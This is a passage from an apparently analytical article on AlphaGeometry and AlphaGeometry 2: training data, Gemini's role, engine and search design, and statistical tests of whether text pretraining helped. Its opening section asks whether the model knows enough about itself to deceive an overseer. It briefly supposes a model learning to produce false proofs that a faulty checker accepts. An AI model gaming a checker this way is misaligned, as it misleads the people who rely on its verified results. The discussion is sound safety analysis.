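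But nothing in the string shows that the engine belongs to the same system as the model, or even that an engine exists. The model would process the lists of facts in the same way if the program had copied them from a student's notebook. In the training data, being provable without extra points is a property of a theorem, like having five points. The closest thing to a name for the engine in AlphaGeometry 2's vocabulary is a marker that opens the analysis. All a model can learn about the marker is which facts tend to follow it.

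Byrnes's imagined oracle had read facts that applied to it and lacked only the knowledge that they did. AlphaGeometry's model has no such facts.

The model also has no information about its own abilities. Its training data contained none of its own suggestions, so it included no examples of them failing. During a search, useless points from earlier rounds stay in the model's input, but nothing identifies them as its own suggestions.

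The nearest thing to self-assessment is the score attached to each suggestion, but the search program never passes the scores back to the model.

The model has information about what one component, the engine, can do, but no apparent source for the concepts of an agent, training or deployment. This is an inference from its inputs and training data, since nobody has measured what the model represents. Strictly speaking, the definition of self-ignorance needs a small qualification here because the data did contain information about one program, though that information is of no use for deceiving an overseer.

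Learning the limits of a checking program could be more worrying in another system. A checker might sometimes accept false proofs. If training rewarded a model whenever the checker accepted its output, the model could learn to produce such proofs without having any concept of a checker. AlphaGeometry's training had no such reward. The limits its model could learn about were also harmless, since they involved true theorems that the engine fails to prove rather than false ones that it accepts.

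### Looking inside the model

Researchers could test much of this by probing, which means recording the network's internal activity on many inputs and training a simple classifier to read some property from it, such as whether the engine can prove the theorem alone. Trinh and colleagues report no probing of their model, and nobody else seems to have published a probing study of it. The materials are available, since Google DeepMind has released the model's weights and vocabulary, and the engine can label as many theorems as needed.

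The main difficulty would be that the classifier might detect only a theorem's size, since theorems that need extra points are probably larger and more complicated on average. To test for this, researchers could collect theorems that the original engine can't prove alone but Newclid, the rewritten engine with the altitude theorem among its rules, can. If the model's activity grouped these with the theorems that need extra points, it would have learned the limits of the original engine, and not just which theorems are hard.

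### What a text-pretrained model might keep

The argument so far covers models that start from random weights. In one of AlphaGeometry 2's three training setups, the developers fine-tuned Gemini models that had already been trained on mathematical text. These models may have had some information about AI before fine-tuning, so the question is whether any of it remained after they were trained on geometry.

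Chervonyi and colleagues did not test what the model could represent about itself or the program it worked with. They describe the starting point as a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on public mathematics datasets, but this doesn't establish how much of its training text was about AI. Mathematical text written by people is likely to mention olympiads, computers and mathematicians, but it may contain little about how developers train and test language models.

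This model and one of the same size trained from scratch reached the same prediction error after about 200 billion symbols of geometry, or roughly 60 for every weight in the network. Neural networks that switch to a new task often get much worse at the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and training on geometry does nothing to protect what a model has learned about other subjects.

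However, nothing in the training specifically removes that knowledge, and two features of the models might help preserve some of it. Gemini's vocabulary is very large, and geometry uses a tiny part of it, even when the proofs are in English sentences such as "Construct points d e f g such that a d g are collinear". A word like "server" never appears in the input, so training is unlikely to change its input representation much.

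The models are also mixtures of experts, networks that use only a few of their many sub-networks for each symbol. The sub-networks rarely used for geometry would change the least, but there may not be many of them, because developers usually train such models to use their sub-networks fairly evenly.

One hint that text pretraining had a lasting effect is that the pretrained model generated slightly different points from the models trained from scratch on the same geometry data. But two models that start from different random weights would probably also differ a little. Even if the pretraining did cause the difference, the model could have retained only a habit from mathematical writing, and no facts about AI.

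To test what the fine-tuned model still knows about AI, researchers could train it briefly on a small amount of ordinary text, enough for it to answer questions again, and then ask about facts that text doesn't contain. Asking it without this training would be a poor test, because it has learned to respond with geometry. They would give the same training to a model that had only ever seen geometry. If the fine-tuned model did clearly better, the extra knowledge must have survived from its earlier training. Testing the original Gemini model would show how much it knew before fine-tuning.

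Outsiders can't easily do this with AlphaGeometry 2, because Google has not released the code for training its Gemini models or for running the full search with them. A possible substitute is the open model in *ZJUVAI/GenesisGeo* (2025). Its developers took Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small text-pretrained model, and fine-tuned it on 21.8 million synthetic theorems to suggest auxiliary constructions. It solves 24 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, so it is good enough to be a fair test case. But AlphaGeometry 2's training set has around 300 million theorems, so GenesisGeo has probably had much less opportunity to lose what it learned from text. Finding knowledge of AI in GenesisGeo would show that such knowledge can survive this kind of fine-tuning, but not that it survived in AlphaGeometry 2.

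Any knowledge that did survive would still need something in the input to activate it, and in use the model receives only geometry. The most likely trigger is a famous problem. A model pretrained on text that included olympiad solutions might recognise one of the problems even in formal notation, and associate it with contests and tests. This would be a weak form of the recognition some general-purpose models show when they are being evaluated.

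The language model in the first AlphaGeometry could at most detect that an olympiad figure was more symmetrical than most figures in its training data, and it had nothing to associate that difference with.

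## What did AlphaGeometry 2 take from Gemini?

A system can be "based on Gemini" without containing anything that a Gemini model learned from human writing. AlphaGeometry 2's developers used Gemini in four ways:

- They adopted its architecture, the design of the network.
- They used its training pipeline, the software and procedures with which Google trains Gemini models.
- They started one group of models from its pretrained weights, which hold what a Gemini model has learned from text.
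- They had a finished Gemini model translate problems into the geometry language.

Only the pretrained weights could bring human text into the language model that suggests points. The architecture and the pipeline contain no text, and the translator runs before the proof search begins.

Press coverage tended to blur these meanings. Scientific American's *Google’s AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math* (February 2025) lists the "integration" of Gemini among the improvements, a word that could refer to any of the four. The model that translates problems is separate from the models that suggest points, but InfoQ's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGeometry2 AI Achieves Gold-Medal Math Olympiad Performance* (2025) describes a single Gemini-based model whose job is to translate problems.

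Chervonyi and colleagues built the translator by translating several dozen problems by hand and putting them in a prompt as examples. Gemini translates each new problem five times, and a sixth request asks it to combine the results. For instance, the premises of the isosceles triangle theorem become `triangle a b c; a b = a c`. The solver receives only the formal translation.

### The architecture and the pipeline

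The models in both systems are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention combines information from different symbols in the input, and a feed-forward network then processes the result for each symbol separately. In an ordinary transformer, every symbol goes through the same feed-forward network.

AlphaGeometry 2's models are sparse mixtures of experts. Layers of this kind contain several feed-forward networks side by side, known as experts, and a small learned component called a router decides which of them to use for each symbol. If x is the list of numbers that represents a symbol and Eᵢ is expert i, the output is

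y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

The router sets gᵢ(x) to zero for all but a few experts, and the computer doesn't have to run the experts set to zero. A layer that uses two of its eight experts at a time still stores all eight, but it does only about as much work per symbol as a layer with two. This lets a model have many more weights without becoming much slower.

Despite their name, the experts in a mixture of experts are random numbers before training, and nobody assigns one of them to circles and another to people. A mixture of experts that starts from random weights and is trained only on synthetic proofs contains no more information about AI than the first AlphaGeometry's model.

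The pipeline brought more careful tuning. The first system was trained mostly with a software library's default settings. For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues used scaling laws (formulas that predict how training will go at different sizes) to help set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They also used the largest batches their hardware allowed and trained in one phase instead of two.

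A Gemini-based model can also be small. The team's learning curves cover models with 51 million, 176 million and 3.3 billion parameters, and the smallest is about a third the size of the first AlphaGeometry's model.

### Three ways of training the models

Chervonyi and colleagues trained models in three setups, all with Gemini's architecture and pipeline:

| Setup | Starting weights | Training data for geometry | Human text? |
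|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch in the geometry language | Random | Synthetic proofs | No |
| Fine-tuned Gemini | A Gemini model specialised in mathematics | Synthetic proofs in English sentences | Yes, in the earlier training |
| From scratch with diagrams | Random | Synthetic proofs, each with a picture of its figure | No |

The first setup is closest to the original AlphaGeometry. It uses a custom tokenizer, which splits a string into symbols from the model's vocabulary.

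The Gemini model's weights were adapted to a different vocabulary and to ordinary language, so the team first checked that neither difference would hurt performance. Switching to a general-purpose vocabulary had not changed the number of olympiad problems solved, and neither did rewriting the whole training set in English. The team then fine-tuned the mathematical Gemini model on the synthetic proofs.

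The rewritten proofs are in English, but they follow a template and contain the same information as the formal version, so they are not human text. A model trained on them from scratch learns how the word "collinear" is used in proofs, but nothing about the people who use it. In the second setup, all the human text comes from Gemini's earlier training.

The third setup uses Gemini's ability to process images as well as text. Chervonyi and colleagues explain in their February 2025 preprint that a program draws the diagrams for both training and testing, so they add no human material. Neither the fine-tuned model nor the one with diagrams, used on its own, solved more problems than a model trained from scratch on text alone.

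The journal version, from October 2025, describes the same three setups and adds that the system, like the first AlphaGeometry, uses no reinforcement learning.

### Which models ran at the 2024 olympiad?

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry 2 in July 2024, when it tested the system and AlphaProof on that year's olympiad problems. AlphaProof uses reinforcement learning to prove theorems in Lean. Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the geometry problem, and received full marks.

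That problem asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180 degrees. One angle has its corner at I, the incentre of a triangle ABC, and its sides pass through K and L, the midpoints of AC and AB. Contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers, because an incentre and a midpoint are not closely related. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on line BI so that AEB is a right angle. This makes L equally far from A and E, for the same reason that F was equally far from A and E in the altitude figure. It also creates pairs of similar triangles that connect the midpoint to the incentre, and the engine could then complete the proof.

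Experts, rather than Gemini, translated the 2024 olympiad problems by hand (Google DeepMind, 2025). The solver then took 19 seconds on the geometry problem. Gemini did the translation at the 2025 olympiad, where a fully automated version of the system was given the geometry problem in ordinary language and solved it in 20 seconds.

The best evidence about the language model used in 2024 is Google DeepMind's July announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It describes the model as "based on Gemini and trained from scratch". Taken literally, this rules out pretrained weights but not the models that take diagrams as input, which also start from random weights.

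The paper is consistent with this account. Chervonyi and colleagues write that during the "initial transition" to the new system, "we maintained the AG1 training setup" (AG1 is the first AlphaGeometry). They describe taking up the question of fine-tuning afterwards. But neither the preprint nor the journal version identifies the models used at the olympiad, and the announcement mentions only one language model, although the full system uses several. The contest system was probably not trained on any human text, but this conclusion depends on a short phrase in a blog post.

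If the phrase is accurate, nearly all of the improvement over the first system was in place before any pretrained weights were used. Google DeepMind reported that before the contest, the system could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems from the past 25 years. The later paper reports 84%.

### A language that covers more problems

The 84% is 42 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, a test set made from the 45 geometry problems at the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, with some split into two. The first AlphaGeometry solves 27. It couldn't attempt most of the 15 extra problems, so the gain can't all be credited to Gemini.

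The original geometry language could express 33 of the 50 problems, and the extended language can express 44. AlphaGeometry 2 fails on two of those 44, so it solves at least nine of the 11 that only the extended language can express. On the other 33, it solves four to six more than the original AlphaGeometry did.

Chervonyi and colleagues extended the language in four main ways:

- It can ask for a value, as in "find the angle between AB and CD".
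- It can state linear equations between angles or distances, such as AB + CD = EF. Equations between logarithms of distances cover products too: log AB + log CD − 2 log EF = 0 means that AB × CD = EF².
- It can describe movement, as in "when X moves along this line, Y stays on a fixed circle". These are called locus problems.
- It can place more than two conditions on a point.

AlphaGeometry 2 could not have attempted the 2024 problem without the linear equations. Chervonyi and colleagues give that problem as an example of what the old language couldn't express.

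Locus problems also needed new training data. Each fact that the data generator derives about a random figure holds wherever the freely placed points are. To produce the new data, the generator also records which points control the position of each other point. In the altitude figure, E depends on A, B and C, while F, the midpoint of AB, depends only on A and B, so moving C moves E but leaves A and F where they are.

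The engine has already derived that F is equally far from A and E, so E must keep the same distance from F as C moves. The program can now write a new theorem stating that E moves on a fixed circle when C moves. The circle's centre, F, doesn't appear in that statement, so it becomes an auxiliary construction in the proof. In the first system, the equal distances produced only an example of pure deduction.

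Allowing more conditions on a point also made figures harder to draw. The first system placed points one after another, which fails for a problem about a triangle ABC whose incentre I satisfies IA = 2 IB. The triangle determines its incentre, so the extra condition restricts the triangle itself, and there is no general recipe for placing the four points in order.

AlphaGeometry 2 can find such a figure numerically. A program writes each exact condition c as a function f꜀ that is zero when the condition holds, such as IA − 2 IB. Starting from ten rough figures, it adjusts all the coordinates x at once to make

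Σ f꜀(x)²

as small as possible, with penalties for figures in which, for example, separate points almost coincide. It then takes the figures that come close and solves the equations more precisely. If none works, it starts again. Chervonyi and colleagues tested this method on the 44 problems and found figures for 43.

The six problems that the language still can't express involve inequalities or a variable number of points.

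### A faster engine that accepts coinciding points

The team rewrote the symbolic engine, which made it much faster but left its logical strength roughly the same. Without a language model, the old engine solves 14 of the 50 problems and the new one solves 16. On 25 olympiad problems that the engine can't solve alone, its average running time fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds.

Part of the gain comes from writing the core algebra in C++, a fast programming language, and part from better algorithms. The old engine tried its rules on combinations of points. In the worst case, the work of finding similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points, or about 26 billion combinations for 20 points. The new engine goes through every set of three points once, which is 1,140 sets for 20 points, and groups the triangles by shape, so that any two in the same group are similar.

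The engine finds circles in much the same way. For each segment AB and each other point X, it records the angle AXB. If the angle is the same for two different points, those points lie on a circle with A and B. The engine compares angles in a standard algebraic form derived from facts already proved, not from measurements, so a match proves that the angles are equal.

The extra speed shortens the search for a proof, and in data generation it allows larger figures and stricter filtering.

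The engine's one important new ability is handling two points with different names in the same place, which lets it complete proofs that the old engine couldn't. Suppose two lines cross at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. Proving this directly may be hard, so the language model can suggest a new point Y where the first line meets the circle. Because Y is on the circle by definition, the engine can use facts about angles in a circle to prove that Y is also on the second line. Two different lines cross only once, so X and Y are the same point, and X is on the circle.

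### More and harder training data

AlphaGeometry 2's training set contains around 300 million theorems, three times as many as the first AlphaGeometry's. The random figures are up to twice as large, and the longest proofs have about ten times as many steps. Half of the examples include auxiliary constructions, compared with 9% before. The language model's task is to propose these constructions, and it has about 150 million examples to learn from, up from 9 million.

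This change may explain why one training phase was enough. The first system's second phase focused training on the small share of proofs with auxiliary points, but AlphaGeometry 2's models are trained on many such proofs from the start.

Google DeepMind's announcement put the increase in synthetic data at "an order of magnitude", which doesn't match a threefold increase in theorems. The phrase could refer to the total length of the proofs or to the number of examples with auxiliary points, both of which grew much more.

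Larger figures required a faster way to remove unnecessary points from the examples. The first system's generator tested every subset of the auxiliary points, so 20 points would have required about a million runs of the engine. The new one checks each point once, starting with those that no other point depends on, so 20 points take 20 checks. It deletes a point if the engine can still prove the theorem without it. The result may not be the smallest possible set, because a different choice early on might have allowed more deletions later. But every remaining point has some use, and the model needs to learn from useful points.

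### Several searches that share what they prove

The first AlphaGeometry ran one beam search. When a figure didn't lead to a solution, the system discarded everything the engine had proved about it. AlphaGeometry 2 runs several searches at once and keeps some of those facts. Chervonyi and colleagues call this method a Shared Knowledge Ensemble of Search Trees (SKEST).

When an attempt fails, the program uses a shared database to save the facts the engine proved, but only those about points in the original problem. Suppose a harder problem includes the triangle ABC and the point D from the altitude figure. One search adds E and proves that AD is perpendicular to BC, but can't finish the problem. The database keeps that result and leaves out every fact that mentions E. Another search can then use the result without adding E. This is safe because adding a point doesn't change the rest of the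 figure, so anything proved about the original points is true without it.

The searches differ in how they ask for new points and how they spend their computing time:

- The classic search asks the language model for one point at a time, as the first AlphaGeometry did.
- A second kind lets the model suggest as many points as it likes in one go.
- A third fixes the first relation in the suggestion, such as equal lengths or perpendicular lines, so that the model tries each type equally often.
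- Some searches are deep and narrow, with a beam of 64 and ten rounds, and others are shallow and wide, with a beam of 512 and four rounds.

Several language models serve each kind of search. As soon as one search finds a proof, they all stop.

AlphaGeometry 2 solves 38 of the 50 problems with a single search tree and 42 with the whole ensemble. The results table compares ways of searching, and in the journal version Chervonyi and colleagues added the words "a single search tree" to the label for the lower score. The preprint's label is only "AG2 with AG1 setup", and "AG1 setup" also refers in the preprint to training from scratch in the geometry language. A reader of the preprint could therefore conclude that models trained from scratch solve 38 problems and that Gemini's pretrained weights are responsible for the other four. The ensemble does include different kinds of models, however,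 and the fine-tuned one may have helped with some of the four.

The benefit seems to come more from variety than from extra computation. With a single search tree, the team got the best results with a beam size of 128, four rounds and 32 suggestions at a time, and searching more widely didn't solve any more problems.

They compared these settings on the same 50 problems used for the final score, so 42 may slightly overstate the system's ability. They also ran the full system on 30 of the hardest problems that experts had proposed for past olympiads but that never appeared in one, and it solved 20.

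### How much credit is left for Gemini?

Gemini's architecture and pipeline could account for part of the rise from 27 problems to 38, but Chervonyi and colleagues report no experiment that isolates this contribution. They could have tested it by retraining the first AlphaGeometry's network on the new data and running it with the new engine and search.

IMO-AG-30 gives a rough idea of how much AlphaGeometry 2 gained apart from its expanded formal language, because the old language could already express all 30 problems. The first system solves 25 of them, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves 28 with a single search tree. The gain of three is the combined effect of the new network, the engine, the data and the analysis string, which gives the new models a summary of the engine's results. The first system left only five problems unsolved, so the test could show only a slightly larger gain.

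The training curve also suggests that a powerful network was not the main factor. With the extended language and the new engine, one of the new models matched the first AlphaGeometry's total of 27 out of 50 problems after only 250 training steps. By then it had seen about 200 million symbols, roughly a thousandth of the geometry data that the 3.3-billion-parameter models went through before their prediction errors converged.

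The full system can express two problems that it can't solve. Both call for advanced techniques such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines, and the engine has no rules for these techniques. A proof without them may exist, but Chervonyi and colleagues expect that it would be longer and need more auxiliary points.

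## Did training without human text cost solving power?

Chervonyi and colleagues trained two 3.3-billion-parameter language models on the same synthetic geometry proofs, one starting from random weights and the other from a Gemini model already trained on mathematical text. The two did about equally well on the 50 olympiad problems.

This is the most direct evidence on whether training without human text made the language model worse at solving problems, and it suggests the loss was small or zero. But only a large benefit from text would have shown up on these problems, and the pretrained model did help when it ran alongside other models.

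### Three experiments, one change at a time

Before fine-tuning Gemini, the team checked that using a general-purpose vocabulary and writing proofs in English did not reduce solving power. Without those checks, a loss from either change might have hidden a benefit from mathematical text by cancelling it out.

The vocabulary result surprised the team because many researchers suspect that tokenizers are a major reason language models struggle with mathematics. A general-purpose tokenizer may split a word such as `eqangle`, the relation for equal angles, into pieces that mean nothing in geometry.

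The English result was also unexpected, since strict notation might have prevented obvious mistakes. But the English was very regular, with a numbered label after each fact, so the experiment is weak evidence about looser prose.

The fine-tuned Gemini model performed "on par" with both the 3.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and smaller models. According to a footnote in the paper, even larger models trained with supervised learning achieved the same results.

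| What changed | Effect on olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|
| Custom tokenizer to general-purpose tokenizer | None |
| Geometry language to English | None |
| Random weights to weights pretrained on mathematics | None that the team reports |
| Text alone to text with a diagram | No improvement |

Chervonyi and colleagues give no separate scores for these models and report no repeated training runs. Two models can also solve the same number of problems without solving the same ones.

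### Why equal prediction error is weak evidence

The two 3.3-billion-parameter models also ended up predicting proofs equally well. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −log p over all the symbols in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.05 means the model typically gives the correct next symbol a probability of about 95%. The pretrained model started with a lower loss, but this advantage disappeared during training.

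Most of the symbols in a training string belong to the problem statement or the engine's deductions. During a search, the system uses the model only to suggest points, which take up a small part of each string. A large improvement in choosing points could therefore have almost no effect on the loss.

If one model is twice as likely as another to write the right construction in a string of 200 symbols, its total log-probability for the string is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over the 200 symbols, this lowers the loss by about 0.003. Half the training examples contain no construction, so the average difference would be even smaller. Nobody would notice it on the published plot, whose scale runs from 0.04 to 0.14.

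Chervonyi and colleagues describe the loss as a proxy and point out that it compares the model with one particular proof when a problem may have several. They also built an evaluation set of problems that all need auxiliary points, which would have been somewhat more informative, but their published curves for these two models do not include it.

### Does the pretrained model help the ensemble?

The best evidence that human text helped comes from the search ensemble, in which several models and search trees share proved facts. The fine-tuned model was no better alone, but it suggested slightly different points from the models trained from scratch. Chervonyi and colleagues found that combining the models and sharing facts between them raised the overall solve rate, and they conclude that the models had learned slightly different skills.

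The mathematical text may not explain the improvement, because the model that takes diagrams as input showed the same pattern without any human text. Its training looked promising, but it was no better on its own. It too suggested slightly different points and improved results when combined with other models.

The team offers several reasons why diagrams may have added so little. Olympiad figures are crowded, and the network cuts a picture into patches, which loses some spatial information. The analysis string also gives the model much of the picture's content as text, since it lists facts that hold numerically in the diagram. Many contestants solve hard geometry problems with coordinates or complex numbers, so a picture may not be essential.

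If these explanations are right, the diagram model probably helped the ensemble because it differed from the other models, not because of anything it learned from pictures. The same could be true of the model pretrained on text.

A small calculation shows how much a difference between models can help on its own. In this hypothetical example, problems X and Y each need one right point. Each suggestion from model A has a 10% chance of being right on X and a 0.5% chance on Y. Model B's chances are reversed, so neither model is better overall.

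| Search | Chance of solving X | Chance of solving Y | Average number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 32 suggestions | 97% | 15% | 1.11 |
| A, 64 suggestions | 99.9% | 27% | 1.27 |
| A and B, 32 suggestions each | 97% | 97% | 1.94 |

Doubling the number of suggestions from A helps only a little, since most of them go to a problem A would have solved anyway. Taking the extra suggestions from B instead nearly doubles the average. The calculation is the same whether B differs from A because of human text, diagrams or different random starting weights.

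Variety mattered even within a single model, since AlphaGeometry 2's models did much better with 32 varied samples than with only their most probable output. Too little randomness made the suggestions too similar, and too much produced more constructions with invalid syntax.

GenesisGeo, the open solver built on the text-pretrained Qwen model, also gained from combining models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that it solves 24 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 with one model and 26 with two. They don't explain how the two models differ, but Qwen is the only starting point they mention. If both started from Qwen, the gain of two problems came from adding a second model pretrained on the same human text.

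### The missing control

To separate text from variety, the team would have had to build three ensembles:

1. An ensemble made up only of models trained from scratch.
2. The same ensemble with the fine-tuned Gemini model added.
3. The same ensemble with one more text-free model added instead, of the same size but with different random starting weights.

All three should get the same total computing time. If the second ensemble solved more problems than the third, the mathematical text would have helped beyond the variety that any extra model adds. If they solved about the same number, any extra model would have worked as well.

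Chervonyi and colleagues don't report any of these runs. They also don't say how many more problems the ensemble solved because it included the fine-tuned model, or which ones.

Logs of the successful searches would be an easier source of evidence. Each proof contains particular auxiliary points and may use facts from another search tree, so researchers could use the logs to identify which model supplied the decisive steps. If the fine-tuned model had supplied them for several problems that the other models repeatedly failed to solve, the case that training on text helped would be stronger, though another model trained without text might have done the same.

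### What separates 38 solved problems from 42?

The full system solves 42 problems, and a single search tree solves 38. The preprint's label for the lower score suggests that its model was trained from scratch, so probably on no human text. But the full system also searches in more ways, shares proved facts and uses several models, so we can't tell from these scores how much the pretrained weights contributed.

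The search is a likely explanation for two of the four problems. On IMO-AG-30, the single tree solves 28 problems and the full system solves all 30. In a later version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues note that AlphaGeometry 2 needed more than ten auxiliary points for two problems in that set, Problem 6 from 2008 and Problem 3 from 2021. The classic search adds one point per round, and a single tree worked best with four rounds, so it could not have found proofs with that many points. Other trees in the ensemble can add many points at once.

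These may not be the two problems that the single tree missed, because shorter proofs can exist. Zhu and colleagues proved the 2008 problem with two auxiliary points, where AlphaGeometry 2 had used 13. But these problems are the obvious candidates, and solving them would have required a different search, not a model trained on human text.

Even without these other explanations, four problems would be too few to rule out chance. The coin-toss calculation for the first AlphaGeometry's ablation was a simple sign test, which counts only the problems that one system solves and the other doesn't. If the systems are equally good and there are n such problems, the two-sided probability that all of them favour the same system is

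p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If the full system solves all 38 problems that the single tree solves and four more, p is 0.125, above the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use.

| Solved only by the better system | Solved only by the other | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |

At least six problems must favour one system if none favour the other. If one problem favours the other system, the requirement rises to eight.

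The ensemble may well be better than a single tree, since it has more ways to search. The calculation shows only that a difference of four on this test would be weak evidence even if nothing but the text had changed.

### How large a benefit could the test have missed?

The same reasoning applies to the direct comparison between the two 3.3-billion-parameter models. Of the test's 50 problems, the engine solves 16 without a language model, and the geometry language can't express another six. A better language model could make a difference only on the remaining 28.

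If the model trained from scratch solved 38 problems, the best result the paper reports for a single tree, it would have solved 22 of the 28 and left six. To show an advantage at the 5% level, the pretrained model would have had to solve all six without failing any that the first model solved. Even the full ensemble failed to solve two of those six, so a statistically significant advantage from pretraining on text was almost impossible on this test.

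The tie still makes a large benefit from pretraining unlikely. The full system eventually solved four of the six problems. If pretraining had given the model a 50% chance of solving each of those four, it would have gained two problems on average and none only about one time in 16. With a 25% chance on each, it would have gained one on average and none about one time in three. If "on par" means an exact tie, the comparison is fairly good evidence against an average gain of two or more problems, but poor evidence against an average gain of one.

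These figures depend on the problems being independent, and some aren't. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, lists five olympiad problems that each appear as two entries in the 50: 2002 Problem 2, 2003 Problem 4, 2004 Problem 5, 2008 Problem 1 and 2009 Problem 4. The two halves of each problem share much of their diagram, so a model that finds a useful point for one may also find it for the other. A 6–0 result that included both halves of one problem would be weaker evidence than the sign test suggests.

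Larger models had a lower loss on the training data, on new synthetic problems and on olympiad proofs, yet the 3.3-billion-parameter models solved no more olympiad problems than smaller ones. Training on human text could also have improved prediction without the improvement showing in the number of problems solved.

However, this also suggests that the language model was no longer the system's main limit. Once the model could suggest good enough points, solving the remaining problems may have depended on the search and the engine's rules. In that case, human text would have done little to help AlphaGeometry 2 solve more problems, even if it improved the model's knowledge of mathematics.

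A harder test would help settle this. The full system solved only 20 of the 30 difficult problems that were never used in an olympiad, so that set leaves more room for improvement. Chervonyi and colleagues report results on it only for the full system, but they could run both 3.3-billion-parameter models on the same problems.

A larger test would help too. The later GenesisGeo paper reports results on HAGeo-409, a collection of high-school and olympiad problems of which the original AlphaGeometry solves only 112. Zhu and colleagues compare a version of their newer model trained on text-based tasks with one also trained on diagram-based tasks. The second version solves one more of the 30 olympiad problems (29 against 28), but eight more in the larger collection (278 against 270).

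Even a net gain of eight problems may not be statistically significant, because significance also depends on how many problems only one of the two models solved. The p-value would be about 0.008 if the model with diagrams solved eight extra problems and lost none, but about 0.2 if it gained 20 and lost 12. To compare training from scratch with pretraining on text, researchers would need to publish the result for every problem as well as the totals.

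### Can outside systems fill the gap?

GenesisGeo offers a rough comparison. Its first version trained on about as much data as the AlphaGeometry model that was given only a fifth of the original proofs. With one model, GenesisGeo solved 24 problems, while the reduced AlphaGeometry solved 21. This could mean that GenesisGeo's text pretraining makes up for a smaller training set.

But the systems differ in other ways that could explain a gap of three. GenesisGeo's language model has about four times as many parameters. Its training set contains more than 3 million examples with auxiliary constructions, while a fifth of AlphaGeometry's data would contain about 1.8 million.

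The engines also differ. GenesisGeo builds on Newclid, which has additional rules, including Pythagoras' theorem. In the later version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues report that their engine solves 16 of the 30 problems without added points, two more than AlphaGeometry's. If the first version's engine was equally strong, it could account for much of the difference.

Seed-Geometry, Chen and colleagues' geometry solver, is much closer to AlphaGeometry 2 in scale. Its developers took a language model already pretrained extensively on code and mathematics and trained it on 230 million synthetic problems that require auxiliary constructions. Seed-Geometry solves 43 of the 50 olympiad problems, one more than AlphaGeometry 2.

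Seed-Geometry and AlphaGeometry 2 differ on seven problems, although their totals differ by only one. Seed-Geometry solves four of the seven, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves the other three.

Human text also doesn't seem necessary to explain any of the seven problems that only one system solves. The three that only AlphaGeometry 2 solves require a calculation, which Chen and colleagues say may suit its algebraic engine. Of the four that only Seed-Geometry solves, two can't be expressed in AlphaGeometry 2's language, and AlphaGeometry 2's engine lacks suitable techniques for the other two. Seed-Geometry's language has ready-made constructions for some advanced ideas, such as the point from which one circle looks like an enlarged copy of another.

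Chen and colleagues also used statistics from more than 20 years of competition problems to guide Seed-Geometry's data generator. Human mathematics therefore influenced both the model's starting weights and its synthetic training data. They report no version trained from scratch, so their result can't show how much either influence helped.

### Which human text did the experiment test?

Google DeepMind's comparison is the only one here that holds the geometry data and model size fixed. Its meaning depends on the pretrained model's earlier training data. Chervonyi and colleagues mention only public mathematics datasets and refer readers to Google's Gemini 1.5 report for details. They don't say how much general text the model was trained on, or how much of the mathematics concerned geometry.

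The labels on the learning curves can be read in two ways. One model is labeled "baseline + AG" and the other "baseline + math + AG", where AG stands for the synthetic geometry data. Since the first model started from random weights, "baseline" presumably means the network design. Taken literally, then, the labels mean that the second model was trained only on mathematics before the geometry data, and may never have been trained on ordinary prose.

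Elsewhere, however, the team describes its starting models as pretrained and specialised in mathematics. That could mean a general Gemini model with extra mathematical training. Such a model would have been trained on text about far more than mathematics, so the experiment would have tested the effect of a much broader range of human writing.

In either case, the tie is mainly evidence about mathematical text, the kind that seemed most likely to help. General writing about people and the world is less obviously relevant to choosing a point in a figure. It might matter more for a solver that had to understand a problem in ordinary language or explain its proof, but in AlphaGeometry 2 a separate Gemini model interprets the problem and the engine writes the proofs.

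The result also comes from a single laboratory and a task with unusually plentiful training data. Both models learned from around 300 million synthetic theorems, about half of which demonstrated the exact skill they would need. Human text could therefore help only by adding something the models had not already learned from those examples.

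## When does pretraining on human text help a theorem prover?

Pretraining on mathematical text gave AlphaGeometry 2's language model a lower prediction error at the start of training, but the advantage was gone after 200 billion symbols of geometry. In other areas of theorem proving, text pretraining has made a large difference that lasted to the end of training. The most likely reason is that a geometry program can generate as many training proofs as its developers' computers allow, while provers for general mathematics have mostly learned from libraries that people wrote.

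### How much data is a head start worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the head start from pretraining in units of data. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from random weights and others from weights pretrained on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and it roughly follows a simple law:

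D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the size of the Python dataset for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of symbols.
- k, α and β are constants that depend on the kinds of data. For English text and Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

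AlphaGeometry 2's fine-tuned Gemini model had 3.3 billion parameters. For a model of that size, the law gives these values:

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Extra Python that pretraining is worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 2.5 billion | 12 |
| 2 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.9 |
| 20 billion | 5.6 billion | 0.28 |
| 200 billion | 8.5 billion | 0.04 |

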